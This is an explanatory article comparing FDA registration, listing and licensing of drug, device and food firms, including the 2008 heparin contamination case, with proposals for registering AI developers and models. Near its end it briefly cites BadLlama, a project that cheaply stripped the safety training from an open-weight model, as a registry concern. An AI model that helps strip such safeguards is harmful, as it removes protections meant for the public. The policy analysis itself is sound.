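# Registration and Licensing of AI Developers

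## What registration, listing and licensing are

Governments use registration and licensing to oversee industries whose products can hurt people. Registration requires a company to tell a regulator who it is and where it operates. Licensing makes an activity or a sale illegal without the regulator's permission, which the regulator can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. The United States has licensed makers of vaccines since 1902, and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now keeps registers of firms that make drugs, medical devices and food. Since 2023, researchers, executives and legislators have proposed similar rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

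People in these debates use "registration," "listing" and "licensing" loosely. Some call for registration and then describe a license, and a company may boast that it is registered with an agency that has never examined its product. The terms are easier to tell apart by whether each tool lets the state know about a company, ask it for something, or refuse it permission.

### Knowing, asking and refusing

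Registration lets the state know which firms exist. In drug law, firms register each of their establishments. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Foreign and Domestic Establishment Registration and Listing for Human Drugs* (2016) defines an establishment as a place of business under one management at one location, so a company with plants in four towns has four to register. Listing requires a registered firm to report each drug it makes for sale, under a separate identifier. Neither duty lets the regulator decide whether the firm may operate. A company that presents its registration as a sign of official approval commits the offense of misbranding, the legal term for false or misleading labeling and several related faults.

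Registration is still compulsory. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* made failure to register a violation and declared any drug from an unregistered American plant misbranded. The government can therefore punish a firm for not registering, but it cannot reject a firm that files. Food is a partial exception because, since 2011, the FDA has been able to suspend a food facility's registration, and a suspended facility cannot lawfully ship food. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, reserves that decision to the FDA's Commissioner. Food registration therefore works a little like a license that every applicant receives but the FDA can suspend.

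Registration also gives the state grounds to question the registrant. The FDA can inspect a registered drug plant and require its owner to explain why a particular drug needs no approval. Notification is a duty to tell the regulator about a specific act, usually beforehand, which gives officials time to ask questions or object. The "510(k) notification" that makers of many medical devices file is much closer to a license than to a notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, the filing must demonstrate that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it is one of two main routes through a compulsory review before sale.

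Of the three, only licensing lets the government refuse permission in advance. A license can cover a place, an activity or a product. American law uses "license" for biologics (vaccines, serums and other products from living sources) and "approval" for ordinary drugs, but selling either without permission is illegal. Approval regulation is a stricter form of licensing, in which a product can be sold only after the government accepts evidence from required tests.

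How much a license achieves depends on the grounds for refusing it. *Early Developments in the Regulation of Biologics* (Coleman, 2016) describes how the Public Health Service, which ran the 1902 licensing scheme, could not refuse a license on the grounds that a product did not work. Its officials therefore read the law narrowly, so that fewer worthless medicines would carry the prestige of a government license.

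Certification is a finding, by a government or a private body, that a product or facility meets a standard. Where it is voluntary, a firm can sell without it. Where the law requires it, certification amounts to a license. FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law* gives examples of compulsory certification. The agency had to test and certify insulin for purity and potency from 1941, and had to test and certify penicillin from 1945. The penicillin requirement later grew to cover all antibiotics and ended in 1983. Under the 1962 law, officials deciding whether to exempt an antibiotic from certification had to consider whether its maker had produced fifty consecutive compliant batches within eighteen months.

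### The FDA and the laws behind its registers

The FDA is a federal agency within the Department of Health and Human Services. It is responsible for the safety of drugs, biologics, medical devices, cosmetics, radiation-emitting products and much of the food supply, and for the effectiveness of drugs and devices. Its 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the technology industry. The Federal Trade Commission, whose consumer-protection and competition cases made up most American regulation of AI at the time, had a budget of $430 million in 2023.

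Congress built the FDA's registers and licenses piece by piece, often after a disaster:

- 1902, Biologics Control Act: makers of vaccines, serums and antitoxins need a yearly license for each establishment, a rule that USP's *1902 Biologics Control Act* traces to deaths from contaminated diphtheria products.
- 1938, Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act: a firm must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and officials may inspect factories.
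- 1962, Drug Amendments: a firm must also prove that a new drug works and obtain approval before sale, and drug establishments must register.
- 1972, Drug Listing Act: registered firms must file a list of the drugs they make and update it twice a year.
- 1976, Medical Device Amendments: device makers must register, and some devices need approval before sale.
- 2002, Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act: food facilities must register.
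- 2011, Food Safety Modernization Act: the FDA gains the power to suspend a food facility's registration.

The United States began licensing vaccines sixty years before it began registering drug plants. Licensing produces a register as a by-product, because firms have to come forward to get a license. Most drugs on sale in 1962 didn't need one. The register that Congress created that year covered drug plants but not the drugs they made. Ten years later, in the preamble to the Drug Listing Act, U.S. Congress (1972) conceded that the government had "no ready means of determining" which drugs the registered plants were producing, short of inspecting them.

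### One factory, from registration to recall

Suppose a fictional company called Marlow opens a plant in Dayton, Ohio, and starts pressing aspirin tablets. The rules in this example are real.

Marlow must register the plant within five days of starting production. It files electronically, giving the names of its officers and directors, the plant's address and operations, and a contact person. It must also give an identification number for the plant itself, not for corporate headquarters, according to the FDA's *How to Register a Drug Establishment*. By the end of the next business day, Marlow's name appears on the FDA's public website, though no official has visited the plant or judged its quality. Marlow must renew every year between October 1 and December 31, and the FDA removes expired entries from the site. If the plant were in another country, Marlow would have to register before its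 first tablets reached the United States and name a U.S. agent, which cannot be a mailbox or an answering service.

Within three days of registering, Marlow must list the aspirin. It submits the label, the ingredients and the names of the other plants that helped make the tablets, including the maker of the active ingredient. The FDA assigns a National Drug Code, a ten- or eleven-digit number that identifies the firm, the product and the package. Aspirin is an old drug that firms may sell without individual approval, so Marlow can now sell the tablets without anyone's permission, though they must meet federal manufacturing standards.

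Marlow's next product, a new pill for high blood pressure, does need permission. Under the 1962 law, nobody may ship a new drug across state lines without an approved application. Once Marlow sends in its test results, the government has 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, to approve the application or offer Marlow a hearing. It must refuse if the safety tests are inadequate or their results are bad, if the evidence that the pill works falls short of "adequate and well-controlled investigations", if the plant's methods cannot keep the pill pure and at the right strength, or if the label is misleading.

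The government must withdraw approval if new evidence of danger emerges. The company can have a hearing first if it wants one. Since 1972, a company can also lose its approval if it repeatedly or deliberately fails to update its listing.

Inspectors arrive with credentials and a written notice. In a plant that makes prescription drugs, they may examine records, processes and controls, but not financial or pricing data. In 1962 Congress required inspectors to visit every registered plant at least once every two years. Current U.S. law still ties inspection to registration but sets the timing by risk.

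Then a pharmacist reports that some of the blood-pressure tablets are twice their stated strength, and Marlow recalls the batch. The drug code on the bottle identifies the product and package, and the lot number identifies the production run. The listing shows which other plants contributed, which matters if the fault began with a supplier that also sells to Marlow's competitors. The registration names a contact who must answer the FDA in an emergency. These records don't retrieve tablets that patients already have at home. The AI Now Institute judges that once a drug is on the market, the FDA has significantly weaker powers and a significantly worse record of using them.

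### Three similar names

A patient registry is a database that researchers use to follow what happens to people who share a disease, a treatment or an implant. A clinical trial registry records studies. The best-known American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, dates from 1999 and began as a way for the public to find trials that were enrolling patients. Neither kind of registry is a register of firms, although both can supply evidence to a regulator.

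An occupational license permits a person to practice a trade such as medicine or pharmacy. Drug law often relies on these licenses. For example, a licensed physician who prepares drugs solely for use in their own practice does not have to register as a manufacturer. The license covers the physician's competence and conduct but involves no official judgment on any particular drug.

### The AI terms

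A model is a computer program whose behavior comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) explains that the weights start out random and that the system has no useful abilities until it has processed enormous amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and computers powerful enough to run them can use the model.

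Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Laws state it in operations, and a compute threshold is a set amount, such as 10^26 operations, above which a rule applies. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, usually with a smaller and more specialized set of data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models.

Release means making a model available to people outside the company. A developer can keep the weights to itself and offer access through a chatbot or through an interface for other companies' software. It can also publish the weights so that anyone can download and change the model, which is then called open-weight. Developers who publish weights often attach a "license", but this is a copyright license, which sets terms between the developer and the user and does not involve the state.

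Internal use means that the developer's own staff use the model, either before its release or without ever releasing it. The pill factory has no good equivalent, because Marlow's tablets do nothing while they sit in the warehouse. A company can use an unreleased model every day, and a thief who copies the weights has the whole product.

### How the idea reached AI policy in 2023

Proposals for an "FDA for algorithms" go back to at least 2017. They became prominent in American politics on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In the passage that the AI Now Institute reprints, Altman recommended a government agency that would license AI work beyond a given level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts.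 In drug law terms, his proposal combined a license for the developer with approval for the product.

In July 2023 a group of 24 researchers and lawyers, some employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published the paper that gave the idea its structure. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators how AI is being developed, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for compliance, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisory authority with the power to fine.

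The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It reserves licenses for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and it warns that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It separates a license to deploy a model, which resembles drug approval, from a license to develop one, which would cover theft of the weights and use inside the company. One precedent it cites for the development license is the Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. The paper says little about registration. It discusses voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection as ways for regulators to gain visibility,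 but it doesn't set out what a register of AI developers would contain.

Two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, followed in September with a legislative framework that included a licensing regime for advanced models. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, used the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate how licensing might work at each stage. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. In Smith's account, developers would also have to register with a government body as a step toward a license. Under the drug laws, by contrast, a firm like Marlow can register and sell aspirin for decades without applying for approval.

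Critics objected that such a regime would slow American technology, and the AI Now Institute asked whether a licensing scheme like the one Microsoft was lobbying for would bring real scrutiny or simply favor the dominant companies. By July 2024 the institute thought any American requirement to clear AI products before sale was a long way off, but members of Congress were drafting such bills again in 2026.

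## Registering establishments: how a regulator learns who it oversees

Marlow's aspirin plant was easy to register because one company ran one factory at one American address. In practice, regulators also have to keep track of factories that change owners, foreign suppliers with nearly identical names, and firms that register only to impress their customers.

### Who files, and what goes in the entry

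Under drug law, firms must register if they physically handle the product, meaning they manufacture, repack, relabel or salvage drugs. A private label distributor, which sells another firm's drug under its own name, does not have to register, according to FindLaw's *Who must register*. A pharmacy chain's painkiller can therefore carry the name of an unregistered company, even though the factory that made the drug is registered. If one group owns several plants, the parent or an affiliate may register all of them.

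The legal term for the plant's identification number is "unique facility identifier." Under the rule that CustomsMobile reproduces, a foreign plant must name its U.S. agent and each American importer it knows of, so the FDA has contacts both in the United States and abroad.

Food registration reaches further down the supply chain. The owner, operator or agent in charge of any facility that manufactures, processes, packs or holds food for Americans must register it, including warehouses. Farms, restaurants and shops are exempt. A domestic facility must register even if its food never leaves the state, according to FDA paperwork from 2025. Foreign food facilities need a U.S. agent too, and the agent must accept the role before the facility can renew its registration, according to ProFood World.

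The FDA accepts the nine-digit number that Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial data company, assigns to business locations as an identifier for food facilities. According to FDA guidance, officials use it to check that the address on the registration matches the address linked to the number.

Device makers and drug firms renew their registrations every year, and device makers also pay an annual fee. Food facilities pay no fee and renew only in the last three months of each even-numbered year, so the current window closes at the end of 2026.

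### What makes firms file

The misbranding rule gives American drug plants a reason to register, and imports face a further check at the border. When a drug arrives, the importer must electronically submit the identifier from the foreign plant's registration (FDA, 2021), so an importer whose supplier never registered has no valid number to enter.

Food facilities that fail to register, update their details or cancel an outdated registration commit a prohibited act, and the government can seek an injunction or prosecute. Food Engineering reported that the FDA does not usually tell a facility when it removes a lapsed registration, and that many foreign firms find out when officers detain their shipments at the port. Domestic firms tend to find out when an inspector cites them, according to Food Safety Magazine.

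Since 2011, the FDA has been able to suspend a food facility's registration when food from the facility has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Registration is free, but a facility cannot legally sell food in the United States while its registration is suspended. The burden of proof still differs from that of a license, because the FDA must show that the food is dangerous, whereas an applicant for a drug approval must show that the drug is safe.

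Some firms register because customers mistake registration for approval. FDA officials told government auditors in 2008 that some foreign plants registered without selling anything to the United States, since registration was free and could be taken for an endorsement in their home markets. In July 2026, FDA (2026) warned that needless food registrations were increasing and said that TikTok Shop and other sales platforms were asking sellers for a copy of their registration or a certificate. Some outside "registrars" were also asking for passwords and PINs that would let them change or cancel a facility's registration. The agency said that needless registrations draw its staff away from the facilities that must register.

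### How accurate the registers have been

The best-known test of the drug register came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2008) compared two FDA databases that should have listed roughly the same foreign plants. For fiscal year 2007, the registration database listed about 3,000 plants, while the import database listed 6,760 that had made drugs offered for import to the United States.

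The FDA's registration and import databases both gave wrong counts of foreign drug plants. The FDA did not deactivate plants that skipped their yearly renewal, so the registration database kept factories that had closed or stopped exporting. Officials also did not routinely check that registered plants made drugs for Americans. The same database left out some plants, because a foreign maker of active ingredients did not have to register if its product went to another foreign factory first. The import database listed some factories several times, because customs brokers generated each plant's number from its name and address and did not always type these the same way.

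The two systems could not exchange data, so staff compared entries by hand. Their working list for choosing inspection sites had 3,249 foreign plants, and they could find no record of a previous visit to 2,133 of them. Some of those plants were shipping drugs without ever having been inspected, and others had never shipped anything. The FDA could not tell GAO how many were in each group.

Food facilities raised a more basic problem: whether managers knew what the law required of them. For *FDA's Food Facility Registry* (2009), the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, started with companies that had handled 40 ordinary grocery products, such as eggs, flour and bottled water, and added some of those companies' customers. Investigators reached managers at 130 facilities by telephone and compared their answers with the register.

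Seven of the 130 facilities (5 percent) had not registered, two of them because a new owner had failed to file after a sale. Sixty-two (48 percent) had given inaccurate information or let it go out of date. The errors included 30 wrong facility contacts and 26 wrong emergency telephone numbers. Seven facilities had registered more than once. Just over half of the managers did not know the rules. Five had never heard of registration, and 62 did not know they had to report changes within 60 days.

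The investigators warned that these percentages do not apply to the whole industry, because the sample was not random. The study may well have underestimated the share of unregistered facilities, since it could find only firms that appeared in other firms' trading records. A later study by the HHS Office of Inspector General of weight-loss and immune-support supplements, a trade with many small sellers, found that 28 percent of the companies it contacted had failed to register.

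The FDA's own tests gave similar results for contact details. In one, FDA staff messaged emergency contacts and estimated that both the person and the main way of reaching them were correct for 52 to 62 percent of domestic food facilities. At least one was wrong for another 21 to 31 percent. The rest did not reply conclusively.

### The wrong factory in Changzhou

Heparin is a blood thinner that doctors give to dialysis and heart-surgery patients. Its raw material comes from pig intestines, mostly in China, where thousands of small workshops process the intestines and dealers called consolidators mix the output into larger batches. Other plants refine these into the active ingredient. In 2008 the American company Baxter sold about half of the heparin in the United States.

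In 2004 Baxter asked the FDA to let it buy its active ingredient from a new plant in Changzhou, China, instead of one in Wisconsin. Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), an American firm, owned the Wisconsin plant and was a partner in the Chinese one. FDA policy was to inspect a new supplier before approving such a change, unless the agency had a recent satisfactory inspection on file.

The chemist who requested the check picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a pull-down menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". According to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), the chemist entered the correct numbers for Baxter's application and for the file describing the SPL plant's manufacturing process. The software accepted these numbers with the wrong factory's name. The officials who decided which plants to visit worked from names, so the numbers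 did not help them catch the mistake.

Changzhou Pharmaceutical had passed an inspection in 2002. It made a simple diuretic and a common antibiotic, and making those has little in common with extracting a drug from animal tissue. The official responsible marked it as in compliance, and the FDA approved Baxter's new supplier without visiting it.

Other checks also failed. Baxter's records showed that the company knew the FDA had never inspected the plant. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Heparin* (2012) found that Baxter relied on another company's assessment and did not send its own auditors until 2007. China's drug regulator listed the factory as a chemical plant, so it did not oversee the site as a drug maker.

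Someone in the Chinese supply chain began adding oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a substance that imitates heparin's effect on blood. One FDA official put its cost at about $20 a kilogram, against $2,000 for crude heparin. The standard purity tests did not distinguish it from heparin. SPL later tested its supply and traced the substance back to 2006.

The FDA received the first reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients on January 4, 2008. Baxter recalled nine lots on January 17. On February 18, an FDA compliance official admitted on a press call that the agency had evaluated "another firm with a similar name" (call transcript, FDA 2008). Inspectors reached the right plant two days later and identified it in their report as Changzhou SPL Company, Ltd., which was not the name in the pull-down menu (inspection report, FDA 2008). They found that the plant could not show its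 process removed impurities and had no adequate system for vetting its crude heparin suppliers. Baxter recalled the rest of its vials on February 29, after the FDA had made sure that another manufacturer could make up the shortfall. A warning letter in April effectively blocked the plant's exports to the United States.

The House staff linked at least 81 deaths to the contaminated drug, but the FDA could not confirm that the drug caused any particular death. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) reviewed 94 reports of deaths and explained that many of the patients were already very ill and that the reports lacked the detail needed to tell one cause from another.

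A correct entry may not have prevented the disaster. The House staff conceded that an inspection in 2004 could not have found a contaminant that arrived later. They thought it might have exposed the poor manufacturing controls and the plant's missing registration in China, and either could have led the FDA to refuse the supplier. The FDA never found the original source of the contamination, which probably began further up the supply chain, among workshops and consolidators the agency knew little about. Two consolidators refused inspectors full access in 2008. FDA officials told GAO that they had not pursued the matter partly because at least one of the two did not ship directly to the United States, but the agency's import records showed that both had done so in 2006.

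### The registers since 2008

The main fix was to identify facilities by number instead of by name. A 2012 law added the unique facility identifier to drug registration, and the import rules now require the same number at the border. A broker's misspelling of a factory's name need not create a duplicate record anymore.

The data improved slowly. In 2010 GAO reported that the FDA had not fully fixed the weaknesses in its foreign data. A later GAO review, with figures to June 2016, found the catalog of drug plants more accurate and complete. In 2019 GAO looked at a list of about 1,000 foreign plants that the FDA had singled out because they had never been inspected. Claims Journal (2019) reported that many were not subject to inspection, and GAO said that data problems still made it hard for the agency to identify the plants that were.

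Renewal did more to improve the food register. In January 2009 it listed about 366,000 facilities, which did not have to renew. Congress then required renewal every two years. The count fell 28 percent after the 2016 round, and the 2020 round removed 19 percent of American entries and 29 percent of foreign ones. By July 2023, 200,773 remained, according to FDA's *Food Facility Registration Statistics* (2023). Some of the missing facilities had merged or closed, but a fall of 45 percent suggests that the old total included many dead entries.

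The latest counts for drugs and devices come from FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal year 2025.

| | Drugs | Medical devices | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | every year | every year | every even-numbered year |
| U.S. establishments | 8,895 | 13,328 | 88,774 |
| Foreign establishments | 4,816 | 15,850 | 111,999 |
| Total | 13,711 | 29,178 | 200,773 |
| Date of count | September 2025 | fiscal year 2025 | July 2023 |

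Even an accurate register can be misread. About 35 percent of the drug establishments in the table are foreign, but GAO put the foreign share at 58 percent in September 2023. The shares probably differ because the two counts include different kinds of establishments. More than half of the FDA's total consists of blood establishments, makers of medical gases and medicated animal feed, and other sites that make neither finished drugs nor active ingredients.

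### What an AI developer's entry would need

An AI register that covered only the developers of the most capable models would be tiny compared with the FDA's register of food facilities. Officials could telephone every registered developer, which the FDA has never been able to do with food facilities. Large developers also employ lawyers who would know about the duty to file. Deciding what each entry should describe is harder.

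Tern, a fictional AI developer, has a parent company in Delaware. A London subsidiary employs its researchers, and a Dublin subsidiary signs the contracts with European customers. Tern trains its models on rented computers in Iowa, and the cloud company that owns the computers also sells access to the models under its own brand.

The entry would have to identify the legal entity that controls the weights and can obey an order to withdraw a model, which may not be the company whose name customers see. If the register listed only sellers, the cloud company would appear and Tern might not. Officials also need to know who owns a developer to tell whether it has to file in New York, where the rule covers only developers whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A laboratory could also drop off the register after a takeover, as two of the seven unregistered food facilities in the Inspector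 General's study did when they were bought.

Sites are the part of establishment registration that fits AI developers worst. Medicine stays in the factory until it is shipped, but Tern can copy its model weights from Iowa to another data center in an afternoon, so an address that was right at the yearly renewal might be of little use to an inspector by spring. A useful entry would list the data centers that train the models or store the weights, the company that operates each one, and the offices where staff can access the weights. Tern would have to update the entry when the weights moved, and the 60 days that food facilities get to report changes would be too long.

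The emergency contact should be someone who can shut off a model at night, and the regulator should send that person test messages, as the FDA did. A foreign developer would need an agent in the country who had agreed to serve.

A regulator of AI developers could easily repeat the Changzhou mistake. A hospital reports that a Tern model has given dangerous advice. An official searches for the company, finds Tern Research Ltd. in London, sees that assessors visited last year and were satisfied, and closes the file. But the model came from a team that no assessor has met, in another subsidiary. This would be less likely if each developer had a single number that incident reports, cloud contracts and assessments all had to include, and if the software rejected any number that did not match the name.

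A regulator would also need a way to find developers that never filed. The FDA could see that its drug register was incomplete because customs kept separate records of imports. AI services cross borders without a customs entry. The nearest substitute may be cloud companies' records of who rents their largest computing clusters, but those would not include a developer that owns its data centers.

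## Listing products: what counts as one drug, one device or one AI model

An establishment number identifies a factory, but one factory may make hundreds of products. To act on a report about a faulty tablet, a regulator also needs a number for the tablet. Whoever designs the numbering system must decide how much a product can change before it becomes a different product. Regulators have had decades to work this out for drugs and devices. The question comes up more often with AI models because developers keep altering them after release.

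### The National Drug Code

The code on Marlow's aspirin bottle has a labeler code, a product code and a package code. The product code covers the active ingredient, its strength, the dosage form and similar traits, so a bottle of 100 tablets and a bottle of 500 differ only in the package code.

FindLaw's *What changes require a new NDC?* (2025) reproduces the rule that a drug needs a new product code if its name, active ingredient, strength or dosage form changes, if it moves between prescription and over-the-counter sale, or if the firm alters a distinguishing feature such as color or flavor. A new package size needs only a new package code. Some of these changes have little medical importance, but a clerk can apply the rule without judging whether a change matters. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What restrictions pertain to the use of the NDC?*, using a code on a different drug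 can amount to misbranding, and a discontinued drug that returns unchanged gets its old code back.

The layout of the digits has also caused trouble. The FDA's codes have ten digits in three different layouts, while health insurers use an eleven-digit version and some of their systems omit the hyphens. The agency expects to run out of five-digit labeler codes in 10 to 15 years. FDA's *Revising the National Drug Code Format and Drug Label Barcode Requirements* (2026) shows how issuing six-digit labeler codes could then give two firms' products the same code in insurers' systems. Without hyphens, 10010-001-01 and 100100-001-01 would both appear there as 10010000101. All codes will therefore have twelve digits from March 2033. The change will cost industry about $15 million a year over ten years.

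### Errors in the drug directory

The FDA publishes the listings in its National Drug Code Directory. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's National Drug Code Directory* (2006) compared the directory with First DataBank, a commercial database that companies and government agencies use for drug prices. In February 2005 the directory held 123,856 prescription products. The office estimated that 9,187 products on the market were missing and that another 5,150 were in a pending file, mostly because firms had sent incomplete information. An estimated 34,257 entries, more than a quarter of the directory, were for drugs that had left the market or did not belong in the directory.

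Most of the outdated entries came from firms that had no reason to update their listings. In 54 percent of cases the firm had never reported that it had stopped selling the drug, and in 18 percent it had given an existing drug a new code without retiring the old one. Another 13 percent belonged to firms that had gone out of business. The FDA was also at fault for some of the missing products, since investigators found the company's forms for 9 percent of them in the agency's files.

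The FDA objected that the method probably overstated the problem and pointed out that the share of missing drugs had fallen since 1990. The share had fallen, but the number of dead entries had increased greatly. An earlier review had estimated that 1,400 of the 39,000 products then in the database, or about 4 percent, were listed inaccurately.

Weak enforcement may explain some of this. By August 2005 the FDA had never acted against a firm solely for failing to list a drug, and its staff did not look for unlisted ones. First DataBank had no legal power over drug firms, but its staff chased them for updates.

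The gaps also mattered to other agencies. *FDA's Approval Status of Drugs Paid for by Medicaid*, a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that only 62 percent of the drugs paid for in 2008 by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, had an approved application number in the directory.

Firms now file electronically, and the FDA updates the directory daily instead of quarterly. The agency still does not verify entries before publishing them. The FDA's *National Drug Code Directory* makes each firm responsible for the accuracy of its own listing.

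### Two numbers for a device

A device company lists its devices when it registers and reports what it does with each one, such as making or repackaging it. FDA's *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) also requires most devices to carry a unique identifier on the label and the company to send product information to a central database.

The identifier has two parts. The device identifier is fixed and covers one company's particular version or model. The production identifier varies and can include the lot number, serial number, expiration date or date of manufacture. All pacemakers of one model share a device identifier, while the serial number identifies the one in a particular patient's chest.

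Device law lets the labeler, usually the manufacturer, decide what counts as one model. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unique Device Identification* (2013), a "version or model" means all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition fall within limits that the labeler sets. If a change takes the device outside those limits, it needs a new device identifier. The labeler may never reuse a retired identifier for another device. A firm that relabels someone else's device must assign a new identifier and keep a record linking it to the old one.

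### When a change needs permission

A new drug code only creates a new entry. Whether the regulator must approve a change depends on the risk. Under a 1997 law that the FDA put into effect through rules in 2004, a drug company needs prior approval of a supplement to its application before making a major manufacturing change, meaning one with substantial potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. Baxter's switch to heparin from Changzhou needed the FDA's approval, although changing a supplier is not on the list of changes that require a new drug code, which does include a change of flavor.

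A company whose device reached the market through a 510(k) notification must file again if it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The FDA avoids a rigid list of such changes, so the company must first decide whether a change requires a new filing.

Software that contains AI fits poorly into this system, because its maker may want to retrain it every few months. Since the end of 2022, federal law has let device makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with an application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without filing again. This suits a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, because its maker can state in advance what counts as better performance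 and how far the program may change. A plan for a general-purpose model would be much harder to write, because the developer may not know what the model will be able to do after more training.

### When a changed AI model becomes a new one

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national registers of frontier models, is the fullest attempt to define what counts as one AI model. Its example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced as eight related models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. By 2024 the name covered at least fifty models.

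Under one proposal, developers would group similar models into families. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the most capable version in its family by, say, 20 percent in size, training compute, training data or score on a test for dangerous abilities. Otherwise the developer would report only the version's name. A version released more than two years after the family's first registration would have to go in a new family. To discourage developers from putting all their models in one family, every model in a family would have to meet the requirements for the most capable one.

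The 20 percent rule has a loophole if each new version is compared only with the one before it. Four successive versions, each 19 percent larger than the previous one, would double the model's size without triggering a full submission. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full submission would close the loophole.

McKernon and colleagues base the idea of model families on the FDA's practice of letting one application cover several strengths of a drug. But that practice concerns approval, and each strength still has its own product code in the drug listing. An AI register could combine the two approaches, with one detailed file for each family and a separate number for each version.

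Suppose a fictional developer, Tern, retrains the model behind its chatbot in March and keeps the name. The March snapshot (a copy of the weights fixed at a certain date) should get its own number, because a complaint from February concerns a different set of weights. A short entry with the release date and the previous version's number would be enough, unless tests showed a jump in ability.

Fine-tuned copies could overwhelm a register. If a law firm fine-tunes Tern's model on its own contracts for its own staff, the regulator would learn almost nothing from an entry, which would probably become outdated, like the listing of a discontinued drug. But if a company sells a fine-tuned copy under its own brand, the device relabeling rule is a good guide, and the copy would get a new number with a link to the original. A full submission makes sense when fine-tuning removes safeguards or adds dangerous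 skills. Measures of size would miss these changes, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training. McKernon and colleagues cite BadLlama, a project that cheaply undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Someone who did this for criminal purposes would not file, so the original model's entry should at least record that its weights are public.

New tools are hard to account for in a listing because they don't change the model's weights. Tern might let its model browse the web and run code, or use ten times as much computation before answering. Neither change affects parameters, training compute or training data, so neither would set off three of the four proposed triggers. The fourth depends on tests of ability, and McKernon and colleagues conceded in 2024 that reliable ones did not exist. The developer should have to update the model's entry,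 though the model does not need a new number, much as a drug needs a new product code when it moves from prescription to over-the-counter sale even though the tablet is identical. A simple rule could require an update whenever a developer gives a model a tool for acting outside the conversation, or raises the computation it may use per answer by a set multiple.

Distillation means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. The result is a new model with its own weights, so it should have its own entry. It can keep much of the larger model's ability while falling below thresholds for size and compute, so its entry should name the larger model. McKernon and colleagues would have developers choose data types from a list that includes text, images, audio and genetic data, but the list has no category for another model's outputs. They also would not require developers to disclose their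 data sources at first. Unless developers also had to report distillation, the registry would not distinguish a distilled copy of a rival's best model from other small models.

The AI company Anthropic sells two products built on one underlying model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The best way to register them would be one full entry for the model, with a listing for each product beneath it. A dangerous tendency in the shared weights could affect both products, but a fault in Fable's extra safeguards would affect only Fable. If the register treated them as unrelated models, officials might fix a problem in one and overlook it in the other.

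These difficulties are one reason to attach legal duties to companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, whatever models they make. Under such a law, a developer could not escape its duties by calling a new model an update. Officials would still need version numbers to identify the model that caused an incident.

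### What an entry would contain

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed that developers confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government, but not hand over the weights or data files. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that made deceptive disclosures could lose its registration. Together, these rules would give the government a power close to the FDA's power to suspend a food facility.

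The 2024 proposal, which Hadfield co-wrote, expands on the same idea. Developers would register a model before releasing it publicly and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Drug listing also begins with sale, and under the Code of Federal Regulations it leaves out drugs in trials and transfers between a company's own registered plants. Leaving out unreleased products is a more serious gap for AI, because developers can use a model internally without releasing it.

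The table lists the main fields that McKernon and colleagues propose and ways a regulator might check them. A token is a small unit of training data, such as a word or part of a word.

| Field | What the developer would report | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal entity, emergency contact, family and version names, release date, whether the model is still on the market | Company records; a test call |
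| Openness | Whether the weights, training data and code are public | Search for them online |
| Size | Total parameters, within 10 percent, and the average number active in use | Count them in the weights file |
| Training compute | Operations, including fine-tuning, within 10 percent | Cloud bills, chip numbers and training time |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5 percent, and types of data | The developer's logs |
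| Architecture | General design, with the number and types of layers | Read the code |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | An audit or a simulated attack |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of any tests the developer ran | Rerun the tests |
| Functions | Main uses, in a few plain sentences | Use the model |
| Monitoring | Which signs of harm the developer tracks, and what triggers a response | Compare with past incidents |

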